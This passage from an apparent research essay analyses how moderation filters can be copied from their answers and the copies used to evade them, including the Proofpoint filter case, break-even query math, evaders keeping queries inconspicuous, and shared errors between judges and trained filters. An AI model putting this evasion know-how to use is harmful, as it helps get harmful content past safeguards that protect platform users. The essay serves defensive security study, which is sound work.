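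Other work suggests that the effect occurs with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

#### Plateaus and conflicting errors

The gold score sometimes levels off instead of falling, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments while the proxy's score kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain on the proxy had no matching gain on the gold models. The team attributes the plateau to the usual penalty on KL divergence. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty works much like stopping the search early. An evader who stayed close to ordinary content might therefore waste effort optimizing against the copy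 without doing worse against the original.

The same study also shows that a search can find errors that exist only in the copy. Two proxies, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, learned from the same pool of gold labels and predicted held-out labels with the same 79.8% accuracy, but they led the search in nearly opposite directions. Chatbots trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in response to at least 97% of questions about things that don't exist. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so for at most 30%, but they left between 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

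The gold models also penalized errors that neither proxy penalized. When a chatbot adopted a user's wrong answer, the proxies scored the response about as highly as one that resisted the suggestion, while the gold models scored it 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Someone who relied on either proxy to predict the gold models' scores would have been wrong about these responses, and a longer search would not have revealed the mistake.

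#### What over-optimisation means for a filter

The gap between proxy and gold score is a problem for a chatbot's developer, because the chatbot gets worse while its measured score improves, but the same gap helps protect a moderation service. The original still blocks some content that the copy rates as safe, so an evader who relies too heavily on the copy submits material that the service catches.

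The protection is incomplete because an evader only has to pass a threshold and could stop near the point where the original's score peaks. Finding that point would require feedback from the original, however, since the copy's score keeps rising beyond it.

Such feedback would also weaken the protection by letting the copy's owner retrain it during the search. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer divides the search into $k$ equal stages, collects new labels and trains a new proxy at each stage, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. By this estimate, an operator has most reason to worry about a copy whose owner can keep querying the original. A copy made once and used without further queries becomes less reliable the further the search goes.

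All these experiments scored response quality on a continuous scale. None involved a moderation policy, so the position of the peak for a copied filter is unknown.

### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers used a copy of a classifier to evade the original, which was part of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial product that filters companies' email. The product wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. The researchers collected these scores, trained the copy on them, and used it to learn what the filter scored favorably.

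The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634, which covers the product up to 8 September 2019. According to the entry, an attacker can use insights from the copy to write emails that receive better scores, with the aim of delivering malicious messages. ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as a successful evasion of the live filter.

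The case shows that premises 1 to 3 can all hold for a commercial filter. Proofpoint's product was an easy target in one respect, because it attached a numerical score to each message, which gave the copier much more information than a decision to block or deliver. Neither catalogue entry reports the copy's fidelity or the share of emails that got through, and neither compares using the copy with sending test messages to the filter and watching the scores. The case therefore doesn't show how often the chain would work or how much the copy contributed.

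## What a copy adds to direct queries and public moderation models

Premise 4 holds only if a copy gives an evader something that neither direct queries nor public moderation models do. A copy can do this, but mainly for someone who wants to get a lot of content past a filter that is hard to query and unlike the public models.

### Three ways to prepare

*SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on models whose internals are hidden, sorts attackers by whether they can query the model interactively, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of their own data. Copying changes an attacker's position by turning answers collected earlier into a model they can query without limit.

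| | Direct queries | Public model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before the first attempt | None | Hardware to run the model | Queries and training |
| What the service can see | Every attempt | Final submissions only | The collection of answers, then final submissions |
| Risk of account closure | Grows with every blocked attempt | Low | Depends on how the collection looks |
| Gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
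| Transfer | Not needed | Depends on how similar the models happen to be | Depends on whether the copy repeats the original's misses |

Gradients measure how small changes in the input would change a model's score. Anyone who holds the weights can calculate them, and they make a search much more efficient. Access to the copies' internals helped in He and colleagues' experiments. But public models provide gradients too, so gradients are a reason to prefer a copy or a public model to direct queries, not a reason to make a copy.

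An evader's risk of losing an account depends on where they test content. A user who keeps posting forbidden messages on a social platform stands out, but a company that sells moderation to other companies expects forbidden content, because its customers forward whatever their users write. If a platform relies on such a service, an evader may be able to open a customer account with the service and test content without making a copy.

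Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider stand-in models a more realistic threat than direct queries, which they expect rate limits to counter in most cases. An attacker with a stand-in contacts the target only to deliver the finished input. However, Fenaux et al. assume that the attacker can train the stand-in on the same data as the target, since such data are usually public. A moderation service with its own policy and labelled examples is less likely to have public training data, but copying the service is a way to obtain the missing labels.

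### How many queries a copy saves

Suppose that a share $m$ of forbidden messages passes the service, and that a share $t$ of those passing the copy also passes the service. One success then takes $1/m$ submissions on average without the copy and $1/t$ with it. If training the copy took $Q$ answers, the copy has saved queries overall once the number of successes exceeds

$$n = \frac{Q}{1/m - 1/t}.$$

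With a miss rate of 5%, the 32% transfer of the earlier example and 2,000 training answers, the break-even number of messages $n$ is about 118. Someone who wants to get one message past the filter therefore has no reason to make a copy, but a spammer with thousands of different messages has one.

A copy saves an evader fewer submissions if a public model is available. If 9.5% of the forbidden messages that pass the public model also pass the service, an evader who uses that model needs 10.5 submissions per success. A copy would then need about 270 successes to save as many submissions as its training used.

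Stricter filters make a copy more worthwhile by this measure. If the service misses only 0.5% of forbidden messages, a success takes an average of 200 direct submissions. A copy that again improves the odds by a factor of 9 reduces this to 23, and after about 11 successes it has saved as many submissions as its training required. But such a copy is harder to make, because only about ten of 2,000 forbidden training messages would be misses, which leaves very few examples from which to learn a pattern.

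The formula ignores the content of the training queries, which matters. If they are forbidden messages, the evader is already testing the service directly, and at a miss rate of 5% about 100 of the 2,000 pass. The evader can then train a copy on the saved answers without sending extra queries. If the training queries are harmless, they attract less attention, but the copy learns little from them about what the service blocks, as the experiment with the medical chatbot suggested. The most useful queries for training an evader's copy are therefore largely the ones that a service has most reason to notice.

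### The case that copying is superfluous

Direct feedback may be enough to get content past moderation without a copy. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), content developed with feedback from one moderation model often passed that model, and about half of it also passed other moderation models.

There are also many good public moderation models. In its comparison of guard models, Artificial Analysis ran Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and several NVIDIA models on servers it controlled. OpenAI's omni-moderation was the only model it had to access through the owner's service.

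OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two more open-weight moderation models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Qwen3Guard. More restrictive terms might deter a company from building a product on a model, but they would hardly stop an evader from practising on it.

If a service runs a public moderation model unchanged, attackers in effect already have an exact copy of its classifier and can compute its gradients. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts it with models such as Llama Guard, which come with built-in definitions of unsafe content. An operator who accepts those definitions can hide little except the threshold. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator supplies the policy and can hide that too, although many platforms publish rules from which an evader could guess much of it.

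### What still separates a service from a public model

OpenAI is a useful test of the objection because it has published measurements of both a public model and a related internal one. The non-profit ROOST, which helped prepare the public model's release, went furthest in equating the two. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a moderation model already used in some of the most consequential products. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that the public models are an open-weight implementation of an approach it developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner.

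The two do not perform identically. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results for the larger public model:

| Test | Public model | Safety Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Several policies at once (accuracy, %) | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| ToxicChat (F1) | 79.3 | 81.3 |

In the test with several policies, a model scored only if it classified the content correctly under all of them. The public model was 6 points behind on that internal test but nearly level on the two public datasets. An outsider with only the public data would have underestimated the difference.

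All these figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, so they don't show how well the public model would predict Safety Reasoner's misses.

Safety Reasoner is also only one layer of OpenAI's safeguards. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power. When OpenAI released a set of policies for protecting teenagers, it cautioned that they did not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. Someone practising on gpt-oss-safeguard therefore lacks the internal policies and the first-stage classifiers, and has only a model related to Safety Reasoner.

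Other services may differ from the public models because they have trained their own. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator with enough data has a reason to train one.

A public model's own errors also limit its value as a stand-in for a moderation service. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested fourteen such models on 79,331 samples, and the model with the highest recall caught 84% of the harmful content. Suppose a service misses 5% of harmful messages and a public model misses 16%. Even if the public model missed everything the service misses, only 5/16, or 31%, of the harmful messages that passed it would also pass the service. If the two models' misses were unrelated, the figure would be 5%, no better than submitting harmful messages at random.

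In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) got past a layered set of safeguards in 33% of cases without access to the target pipeline and 71% with access. Neither figure involves a copy. The 38-point gap suggests how much an attacker can gain from the target's answers, and a copy could preserve some of that gain for later use. But someone who can collect enough answers to make a copy has already had access, and could have attacked the target directly.

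Knowing which public model a service started from may not make the service easier to copy. *Gecko* (2026) tested this with image classifiers that combined public components with private ones. Copies that included the exact public components were not consistently more accurate than copies that were retrained in full. The test measured only accuracy, so shared components might still increase transfer, as matching base models did for He and colleagues.

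### The dispute over secrecy

If private policies and extra layers protect a service from people with public models, operators have a reason to keep those policies and layers secret. People in computer security have long distrusted protection that relies on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it. Claude Shannon later wrote that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. For moderation, this means testing a filter against people who have a copy of it.

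Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy, which creates a false sense of security and leads to weaker designs over time because fewer people examine them.

#### Who finds the flaw first

Park and Park (2026) turned this experience into a mathematical argument in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which system to examine. The first to find a flaw wins, and a hacker's chance of winning depends on skill. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones, and malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw, since selling or exploiting it pays better than reporting it.

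In an invented example of this mechanism, two equally skilled hackers, one well-meaning and one malicious, each choose between examining an open system for free and examining a closed one at a cost of 3. A flaw is worth 2 to the well-meaning hacker and 10 to the malicious one. The well-meaning hacker never examines the closed system, because even certain success would mean a loss of 1. The malicious hacker chooses the closed system, because working there alone earns $10 - 3 = 7$, while competing over the open system earns an average of 5. As a result, the well-meaning hacker reports the flaw in the open system, while the malicious hacker exploits the one in the closed system.

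Park and Park prove that the pattern holds in every equilibrium of their more general models if there are enough hackers. They argue that the number needn't be large. If many hackers choose independently and five are expected to examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. A small platform's private filter may attract fewer than five.

The argument only partly fits moderation, because it assumes that flaws get fixed when well-meaning people find them. A programmer can often fix a software bug with a few lines of code, but correcting a classifier's misses may require retraining, which can introduce new ones. Hall and colleagues report a similar doubt about the comparison with software, because weaknesses in AI systems may be as hard to fix as those in biology. A filter also has many misses, so reporting one doesn't stop an evader from finding another.

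Kerckhoffs could assume that a cipher's security rests on a key, which the owner can replace after a theft while keeping the same machine. A moderation model has no such key, so someone who obtains the whole filter can predict all its decisions until the operator changes it.

#### What secrecy is worth

Hall and colleagues themselves identify a difference that favours secrecy. AI systems rely on measurable stand-ins for what their developers want, and people can game these measures once they know them. Publishing how a filter scores content could therefore make the filter less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security research.

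Fenaux and colleagues tried to measure the value of secrecy, using nine attack methods and 181 image classifiers. Some of the classifiers were hardened, meaning that their developers had trained them to resist altered pictures. The defender chooses a hardened or an ordinary model, and the attacker chooses which kind of stand-in to practise on. For one method, the target misclassified these percentages of pictures:

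| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stand-in | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Hardened stand-in | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If a defender announces that it uses a hardened model, the attacker can use a hardened stand-in, and the error rate is 36.4%. The defender can instead keep its choice secret and use the ordinary model about 22% of the time, which limits the error rate to 36.1%, about a third of a percentage point lower. Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of method and image dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points.

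The team concludes that transparency can harm security. The benefit they found was small, which supports the opposite view at least as well. But the experiment hid only whether the target was hardened, and the attacker could usually guess that. Hiding a whole policy might have a much larger benefit, though nobody seems to have measured this for a moderation service.

The best argument for keeping a filter secret is that an attacker with a copy can practise on it for as long as necessary, and the operator sees only the finished result. Without a copy, the attacker has to query the service, and the operator can log those queries. Yao and colleagues, for example, assume that a provider may audit queries and deny service to clients it identifies as hostile. The operator can also change the filter while the attacker is still querying it. OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner lets it change policies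 faster than it could by retraining a classifier, and that it often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them later.

This argument works only while the filter stays secret, and the low cost of Yao and colleagues' copies suggests that it may not stay secret for long. An operator who relies on secrecy is counting on premise 1 being false.

#### What publication does for testing and small platforms

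Open weights let outsiders run tests that the owner of a private service could limit or forbid. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* could run all its samples through fourteen models without depending on the owners' rate limits. Other researchers can repeat the work on the same versions, whereas the owner of a hosted service may have changed the model in the meantime.

Small platforms have more to gain from publication. McKay, in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, describes ROOST as a $27 million non-profit that builds safety tools for platforms without access to the moderation products that large companies use. Without a public filter, such a platform may have a much worse one or none, so publication is worth the risk that evaders will study the filter.

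ROOST calls gpt-oss-safeguard a permanent shared resource. That permanence also helps evaders, because nobody can recall a public model after discovering a serious weakness in it. Platforms can switch to a newer version, but those that don't will keep running a filter with a known flaw.

Operators can follow much of both sides' advice. They can measure a filter's misses as if the evader had a perfect copy, and still keep the policy text, thresholds and logs secret. Hall and colleagues' version of transparency doesn't require disclosing every detail. But operators can't reasonably treat secrecy as a substitute for the test, given how little it now takes to make a copy.

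### When a copy has real added value

A copy is most useful when direct queries are expensive or closely watched, provided the evader can collect the answers needed to build it more cheaply or less conspicuously than by testing finished content. Sun and colleagues say an extractor aims both to save queries, because of prices and rate limits, and to make the remaining ones resemble normal use. If the service watches every query equally closely, collecting thousands of answers is as risky as testing thousands of messages. Monitoring whole accounts, for example, can cover both activities.

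Public models are poor substitutes for a filter that enforces an unusual policy. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum with its own rules for posts about cheating. Standard harm categories don't cover such posts, so practising on a guard model that uses them would teach an evader nothing about the forum's filter. A copy trained on the filter's answers would learn those rules. The copy adds less if the forum publishes rules detailed enough for an evader to give to a policy-following model.

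Detailed scores are useful for testing messages directly against the service, but they are more useful for training a copy. A score mainly helps with the message being tested in a direct search, but using it as training data also improves the copy's predictions for later messages. This fits He and colleagues' finding that copies trained without scores were less useful for evasion.

Finally, the original has to stay the same long enough for the copy to save as many queries as its training used. In the example with a 5% miss rate, an evader who needs ten passing messages a week would take about twelve weeks to save the 2,000 queries used in training. If the service replaced its model every month, the copy would probably be out of date before then.

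## Why filters trained on a judge share its mistakes

A filter trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's consistent mistakes unless something else in the training corrects them. Premise 5 therefore holds more for some filters than for others. Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance, even when different companies built them, but some models have become more accurate than the models whose outputs they were trained on.

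### Four ways a filter depends on a judge

In the simplest arrangement, a platform uses the judge itself as the filter. It gives the judge its policy and blocks whatever the judge flags. The filter therefore misses whatever the judge misses, and a faithful copy of the judge is also a faithful copy of the filter.

Running a large judge on every message is expensive, so a developer may have the judge label examples and train a much smaller classifier on the labels. Researchers call the judge the teacher and the classifier the student. The student runs without the teacher, so it can pick up the teacher's mistakes only through the labels.

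A reward model can also act as a filter in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a service uses it to choose which of a chatbot's $n$ candidate responses to show the user. More candidates make it more likely that a mistake by the reward model determines which response is shown. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives top marks to 2% of the chatbot's responses, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 16 responses wrongly gets top marks is $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%, and when that happens the user will probably see such a response.

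Finally, a developer can use a reward model to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, as the Qwen team did with Qwen3Guard. The chatbot then does the filtering itself. If the reward model scores certain harmful replies highly, the chatbot learns to give them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward signal from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, and that training pushes the chatbot towards them because high scores are easier to get there. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, so a chatbot trained this way can make the reward model's mistakes more often than an ordinary student would.

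### PreSafe, a safe model's refusals in a small classifier

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PreSafe, a method that trains a small classifier on a larger model's decisions. It addresses a weakness of reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. One 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 70.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test when it reasoned first, but only 3.1% when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning off, the model could therefore serve as a safe teacher for itself.

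The team sends requests to a safe model and labels each refusal 1 and each answer 0. It then trains a classifier to predict these labels, based on BERT, the early language model that He and colleagues also used. The classifier estimates the probability of refusal for each request in a larger set. The reasoning model learns to predict that probability from its internal state before it starts to reason. At the same time, the team trains it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The full training set has about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, and the classifier learns from roughly half that number.

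PreSafe discards the classifier after training instead of deploying it as a filter. But a developer who wanted a cheap filter could stop after training the classifier and deploy it. In PreSafe itself, a mistake by the safe model reaches the reasoning model only if the classifier learns it and the reasoning model then learns it from the classifier.

The classifier's signal had a large effect on the final model. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 53.6% of them when trained without that signal and 18.8% with it. If the classifier had consistently given some kind of harmful request a low refusal probability, the signal used to train the model would have included that error.

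### Which mistakes pass to the student

The training loss determines which labelling errors matter. Suppose the student can't tell certain messages apart, and the teacher has labelled a share $q$ of them "block". If the student gives them all a blocking probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The student thus learns how often the teacher blocks this kind of message.

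If all these messages break the policy and the teacher mislabels a random 20% of them, the student learns to give each one a 0.8 probability of breaking the policy. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks them all and does better than its teacher. If the teacher mislabels 80% of them, the student learns a probability of 0.2, allows them all and does worse than its teacher. A student trained on labels can therefore end up always giving the answer its teacher usually gives, whether that answer is right or wrong.

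Random errors average out fully only when there are enough examples. With a 20% error rate, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 1 in 2,700 for 25 similar messages, but 5.8% for five. Rare kinds of forbidden content are therefore the least protected against random labelling errors. The blocking threshold matters too, because an operator who blocks only messages scoring above 0.9 would let through every message the student scores at 0.8.

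A small student may also fail to learn the distinction behind its teacher's mistake. If the teacher wrongly allows insults in one dialect but blocks similar insults elsewhere, a student that treats them all alike may block both. But failing to learn distinctions can also cause new mistakes, such as blocking harmless jokes that the teacher would allow.

### Two layers that miss the same content

Many platforms use a second filter to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 5% of forbidden messages. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

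$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%.$$

If the second filter learned from the first, or both learned from the same judge, it might repeat 80% of the first one's misses. The share that gets past both is then

$$0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%,$$

which is sixteen times as much. Of 100,000 forbidden messages, 4,000 get through instead of 250. The second layer still helps a little, since the first would have missed 5,000 on its own.

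An operator who tests each filter separately would see the same 5% in both cases. To find the difference, the operator has to run both filters on the same forbidden messages and count how many pass both.

The correlation between the two filters' misses, $\rho$, expresses the overlap on a scale where 0 means independent misses and 1 means identical ones. If both filters have a miss rate of $m$, the second repeats a share

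$$m + \rho(1-m)$$

of the first one's misses. Repeating 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.79.

### Shared errors among language models

Two models can share mistakes even if neither learned from the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and those of 71 models to another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the larger group and 60% in the smaller group. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%.

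In the larger group, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers and correcting for the agreement that accurate models would reach by chance.

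A judge can mislabel answers when it shares the errors of the model it is marking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark 39 models' free-text answers, and all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). These experiments tested only whether answers were correct, but if a judge is similarly lenient about safety, it will tend to overlook harmful replies from chatbots that resemble it.

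Shared errors can also lead to over-blocking. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of these exclusions were presumably correct. In moderation, the equivalent would be a user whose harmless posts get blocked on every platform because all the filters share a mistake.

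#### Panels of judges

A developer might try to avoid one judge's mistakes by taking a vote among several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli measured the value of $n$ judges with the formula

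$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset it was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many judges with that correlation one added, the number could never exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Standard ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

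A vote among teachers protects a filter from mistakes that only one teacher makes, but not from mistakes that most of them share. Teachers from the same family may be especially likely to share mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Qwen3Guard's teachers all came from the Qwen family, although its developers also used human labels.

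#### Judges on safety data

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) included a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, in their tests for *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The judges chose which of two responses was better, and the team compared these choices with the dataset's labels.

| Group of judges | Error correlation, general data | Error correlation, safety data | Independent judges it is worth, safety data |
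|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet their errors overlapped the most. On the general data, each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of the six leading commercial models were only weakly correlated with those of the open-weight models, averaging 0.07 on the general data.

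Some of the overlap may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that choose correctly appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation among their open-weight judges hardly changed. But GPT, Claude and Grok disagreed with only about 8% of the general labels on average, so a small number of wrong labels could account for a large share of their apparent errors.

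Applied to two filters that each miss 5% of forbidden messages, correlations of this size would have the following effect:

| Error correlation | Share of the first filter's misses that the second repeats | Share of forbidden messages that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.07 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 0.29 | 33% | 1.6% |
| 0.60 | 62% | 3.1% |

The measured correlations concern choices between two responses, so they may not apply to misses. Still, the calculation suggests that two filters can lose much of their combined protection even if neither learned from the other. A filter trained on the other's labels is even more likely to repeat the other's misses.

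Hossain and colleagues also tested how judges' shared errors affect models trained on their verdicts. They kept only the examples on which enough judges agreed, a common way to clean training data. Some wrong labels remained because the judges agreed on the wrong answer. When 20% or more of the data was contaminated, small chatbots trained on the remaining examples favoured the better response by a smaller margin, although the effect on how often they preferred it was too small to measure reliably.

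### Reward models with the same training data

Reward models trained on the same labels are a closer parallel to several filters trained on one judge. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the preferences of a larger "gold" model with 7 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, they reversed a random 25% of the labels. The five models had the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples.

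The team then used the five models together to select responses. When it took the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from their average, the gold score no longer fell as the search went further. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with single models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Combining the models thus removed many of their individual errors.

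However, the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes that students inherited from the teacher, because it treated the gold model as always right. If the gold model had a blind spot, a student that reproduced it would have scored better than one that corrected it. A group of students can therefore be a risk for a moderation service, because it can match the teacher more closely than a single student does, including the teacher's mistakes.

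In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the reward models more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each one for every task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about responses that a search had selected, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. In both tasks with human preferences, two models from different pretraining runs picked different best responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

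Combining five models helped, and it helped more if they had been pretrained separately. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time when five separately pretrained models chose it, 87.3% when the five came from the same pretraining run, and 85.3% when a single model chose it.

The models still shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. This happened with the combined score and with three of the five reward models individually. People hadn't favoured lists, which were equally common among the responses they preferred and rejected. All the reward models had apparently drawn the same wrong conclusion about responses unlike their training data. Students can therefore share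 mistakes that their teacher never made, and studying a copy of the teacher wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

Later work has looked for ways to combine reward models with less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with one model that had three output layers, and found that they performed about equally well. This may be because the separate models were already similar. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews this research and notes that methods that improve a single reward model can still leave it with systematic biases.

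### When students correct their teachers

The best evidence against premise 5 comes from students that outperform their teachers. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion (the teachers), using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The teachers were right 79.2% of the time on average. The students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they trained on the teachers' labels.

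The team also looked at test questions that a teacher got wrong but that the student could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the teacher's labels instead, the student still answered 71.9% of these correctly, while a perfect copy of the teacher would have missed them all. Students improved most on tasks where their mistakes had initially been least like the teacher's.

A filter is usually a small classifier trained by a large judge, whereas Goel and colleagues trained large student models with smaller teachers. A small student has less knowledge of its own, so it may correct fewer of its teacher's mistakes than the large students did.

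PreSafe provides some evidence from safety training. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used each reasoning model with its reasoning switched off as its own teacher, and tested teacher and student on WildJailbreak. Their failure rates limit how many of the teacher's failures the student can have repeated:

| Model size | Teacher fails to refuse | Student fails to refuse | Most of the teacher's failures that the student can have repeated |
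|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 24.8% | 24.4% | 98% |
| 8 billion | 27.0% | 20.8% | 77% |
| 14 billion | 14.5% | 1.8% | 12% |

The largest student must have corrected most of its teacher's failures. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the 7-billion-parameter student and its teacher failed on the same requests, so although their failure rates are nearly equal, their failures may overlap almost completely, partly or not at all.

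Besides learning from the teacher's decisions, the students practised refusing requests that the team had collected as harmful. Many filters also learn from human labels and adversarial data (examples written to mislead a model). How much these help depends on where the developer uses them. If a judge always mislabels a certain kind of message and people relabel a random tenth of the training set, nine out of ten labels for that kind remain wrong, and the student will probably still learn the mistake. The developer could correct it by using the same human labels to find where the judge errs, then relabelling all the similar messages.

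Adversarial examples don't correct a teacher's mistakes if the teacher labels them. PreSafe's training set contained many disguised requests written by GPT-5, but each one's training label depended on whether the safe model had refused it. A disguised request that got past the safe model would therefore have entered the classifier's training data as a request to answer.

### A copy of the judge as a stand-in for the filter

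If a service trains its filter on a judge's labels, and a copier trains a model on the same judge's answers, the filter and the copy may both learn the same mistakes from it. The copy may then predict some of the filter's misses, even though the copier has never queried the filter.

In the earlier example of transfer, the judge missed 5% of forbidden messages, and the copy passed 90% of those misses and 10% of the messages the judge blocked. About 32% of the forbidden messages that passed the copy also passed the judge. Now add a filter that repeats 80% of the judge's misses and wrongly passes 2% of what the judge blocks. Suppose also that, for a given verdict by the judge, the copy and the filter depart from it independently. The share of forbidden messages passing the copy that also pass the filter is

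$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 27\%.$$

The filter misses 5.9% of all forbidden messages, and those that pass the copy are more than four times as likely to get through. The copy is almost as useful against the filter as against the judge. If the filter's developers had corrected enough mistakes that it repeated only 20% of the judge's misses, 8% of the forbidden messages that passed the copy would also pass the filter. The copy would still help, since the filter would miss only 2.9% of forbidden messages overall.

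These figures are invented, and measured ones are hard to find. Sun and colleagues compared their copies with the judges they imitated, and the studies of correlated errors and reward ensembles did not involve copied judges. None of them measured how often a copy's misses carry over to a filter trained on the original judge, though such a measurement may exist elsewhere. Measuring this would require a second filter, trained on human labels, for comparison, because a copy can also predict misses that most language models share.

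A copier has to know or guess which judge the filter was trained on. Developers sometimes disclose the judge, as the Qwen team and Chen and colleagues did. If it is a commercial model that anyone can query, the copier can collect its answers directly, and the filter's operator won't see those queries.

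## Defences that prevent, detect or trace copying

Owners of moderation services can make copying harder by returning less information in each answer, limiting how many answers a client can collect, or cutting off clients whose queries look like a copier's. They can also mark their answers to help them recognise a copy later. Each measure works against some copiers, but in recent tests none reliably stopped or identified a copier who sent ordinary-looking queries. Most of these measures also make the service less useful to honest customers, users and auditors.

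### Returning less

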